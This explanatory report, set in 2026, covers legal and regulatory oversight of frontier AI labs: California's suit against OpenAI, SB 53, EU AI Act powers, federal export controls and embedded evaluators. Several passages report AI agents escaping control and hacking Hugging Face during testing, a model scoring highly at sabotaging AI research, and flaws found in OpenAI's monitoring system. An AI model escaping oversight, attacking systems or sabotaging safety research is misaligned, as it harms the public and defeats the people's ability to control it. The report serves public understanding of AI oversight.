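The attorneys general had the most leverage before they agreed to OpenAI's restructuring. They can still sue over a broken commitment, but they can no longer hold up the restructuring to get a better one. They therefore had to anticipate what might go wrong, and some of the commitments are loose. OpenAI adopted its old charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI. But it did not put the charter in the company's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain thinks would have been necessary to make it legally binding. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing new evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

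### From the investigation to the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fifteen states demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

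Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its account. A Senate subcommittee can embarrass a company and gather evidence for a new law, but it can't order the company to change its tests.

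California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the breach. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

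According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*). The larger figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, which aren't the same as confirmed cyberattacks (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

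The state is suing under laws much older than the technology. It claims that OpenAI's statements and conduct were unfair or deceptive business practices, and that its testing is a *public nuisance*, which in law means something that harms or endangers a whole community. Lawyers have long used nuisance law against people who pollute rivers or block roads. The state argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

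Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, make its testing safe and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee its safety. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million customers who had each read a misleading statement, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

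OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, though so far he has sued only OpenAI.

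No court has ruled on the allegations. A judge could take years to reach a final order, and OpenAI could then appeal, as Texas did over its foster care system. The wording of any order would also matter, because a monitor can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet much more easily than whether testing is "safe". A judge may not want to decide whether testing is safe for a company whose own engineers are unsure.

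A few days before Bonta sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court for a more drastic order, one that would make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX suspend further AI development. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT did to its users.

### A fine for breaking its own policy

California also has a law written for advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of such a risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). A company that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue (Counsel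 Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026)).

The first public test of the law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its hacking abilities "high", the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive their developers or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

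OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in a report released with the model. The company also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

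Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when tested on it, with near-perfect scores. This result is a reason to want the safeguards, but outside tests like this don't settle the dispute because they don't show how long the model could work alone or what OpenAI had promised. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

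A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks could reward weaker promises. Suppose one company writes that it will pause training if a model fails a certain test, and another writes that it "may consider" pausing. If both models fail and both companies continue training, only the first company has broken its framework and risks a fine. Its lawyers will probably recommend the second company's wording next time. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that the law lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days.

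There is little evidence yet that the law has had this effect. Stelling and colleagues found many uses of "may consider" in frameworks that companies had written before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause nearly two months after the law came into force, but it cited competition as the reason. The $1 million fine is also too small to explain much. The nonprofit's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in 2025, which values the company at about $500 billion, and the fine is 0.0002% of that. Reputation probably matters more, and it discourages companies from weakening their promises because they have to do so publicly.

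Even so, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the law a low floor, since a company can choose its own framework and change it later. A legislature could set a higher minimum by deciding what every framework must contain and who checks it.

SB 53 also didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One probable reason is that the law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

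Other states have since added to California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general has created a unit to enforce it (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)). From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check every year whether each large developer follows its framework. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). The auditor may find broken commitments that would otherwise be discovered only if a watchdog happened to read the right documents.

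California may also go further. Two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, the state published recommendations for a new law that would include safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### The EU's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, escalating powers over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. These powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid more closely than any American arrangement does.

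Suppose the Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe can evade its developer's monitoring. It can demand documents and information about the model. If these aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If the tests reveal a serious risk, the Office can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Before requiring any of these measures, the Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises in those talks binding.

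A developer that refuses to cooperate or comply can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are four months old. A restriction would normally come after requests, tests and talks, so even an active regulator might not have imposed one yet.

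The Act covers more models than the American state laws do because its threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, against 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face breach, so it is doubtful whether the Office could have stopped that test, even if it had known about the test.

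### Nineteen days without two models

The US government has moved faster, using a power not designed for this purpose. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, whatever the executive order says.

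Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive technology. A model offered online reaches users worldwide, so a company that can't reliably screen out foreigners may have to withdraw it from everyone. An export control order takes effect before any court has examined it, and deliberately disobeying it can be a crime. Bonta, by contrast, has to prove his case before he can get a final order. The Commerce Department imposed its restriction, and Anthropic restored its models, in less time than Bonta needed to open a formal investigation into Hugging Face.

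The objections concern *due process*, the principle that the government should follow fair procedures before it takes something away. A company should know the rule in advance, see the evidence, and be able to answer it and appeal to someone neutral. American export law exempts these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without a published standard, a developer can't tell which tests its next model must pass, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is treating competitors alike. A request from the same officials is also hard to refuse, even though there is no order for anyone to challenge.

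A time limit on emergency orders against AI models would reduce the conflict between speed and fairness. An American federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit would let the government act on the day it discovered a danger, then require it to justify the order within two weeks. It would also help if the government had to state what was wrong, because withdrawing a model removes a danger only for a time, and the company can't correct the danger without knowing what it is.

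### Auditors by the end of December

The federal government's other main arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord's timetable, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

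The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might be expected to apply. A company that wants to make a good impression could fully meet the first deadline by hiring a lenient auditor. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to correct what the auditor finds. It could still have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely advertises its compliance may be deceiving its customers. California accuses OpenAI of something similar.

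### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators on the day Bonta sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them "embedded" assessors because they work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
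|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, mostly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | One run, with a second study not yet fully agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results on unreleased models |
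| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the evaluator's access as not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce isn't taking payment, which protects its independence better than a fee from OpenAI would.

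Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and she thought only two could really talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern may therefore stay quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

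Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from records. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

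These terms improve on those of an earlier trial. In July and August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

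Like OpenAI, Anthropic has redacted such a report. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and disclosed that the public version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Some redactions are reasonable, because a detailed description of a weakness could help an attacker or a competitor. But readers then have to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

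Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the criticism rests mainly on terms that the evaluators published. For similar reasons, American law stopped letting managers choose their company's auditor in 2002. As thezvi also points out, none of the four studies covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the question an auditor would normally start with.

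Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. This could give Transluce's findings more influence, because the evaluators can't order OpenAI to do anything but the committee can halt a release. A detailed outside report may help the committee more than any new power would.

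### A power to block risky training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants Congress to create much stronger powers. His proposed law would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block a risky training run, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

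*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford risk assessments that a new competitor might not be able to, and a rule that slows every company equally helps the leaders stay ahead. But the waiting period would burden the companies with the strongest models most, including Anthropic. Congress could also exempt small developers, as Illinois did by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. And if the danger is real, the law could be worth having even if Anthropic benefits from it.

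In June, OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement in which the government would test the most capable models before release but would not decide whether companies could release them (CSO Online, 2026). A company could then lawfully ignore a failed test, though that might be difficult if the result became public.

Amodei's plan would also let the government intervene before a model is ready for release, but it doesn't settle how to define a risky training run or who would hear an appeal. Anthropic has reason to care because it lost the use of two models for 19 days under a law that gave it few of these protections.

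Congress may now be more willing to act. In July, Mondaq described federal legislation as unlikely in the near term. By late November, Crowell & Moring described large new congressional majorities that had promised to pass AI laws. Any power to block training would still depend on someone telling the government about a dangerous run before it ended. Amodei would rely largely on evaluators inside the labs to do this, and they would need much better access than OpenAI gave its four evaluators in November.
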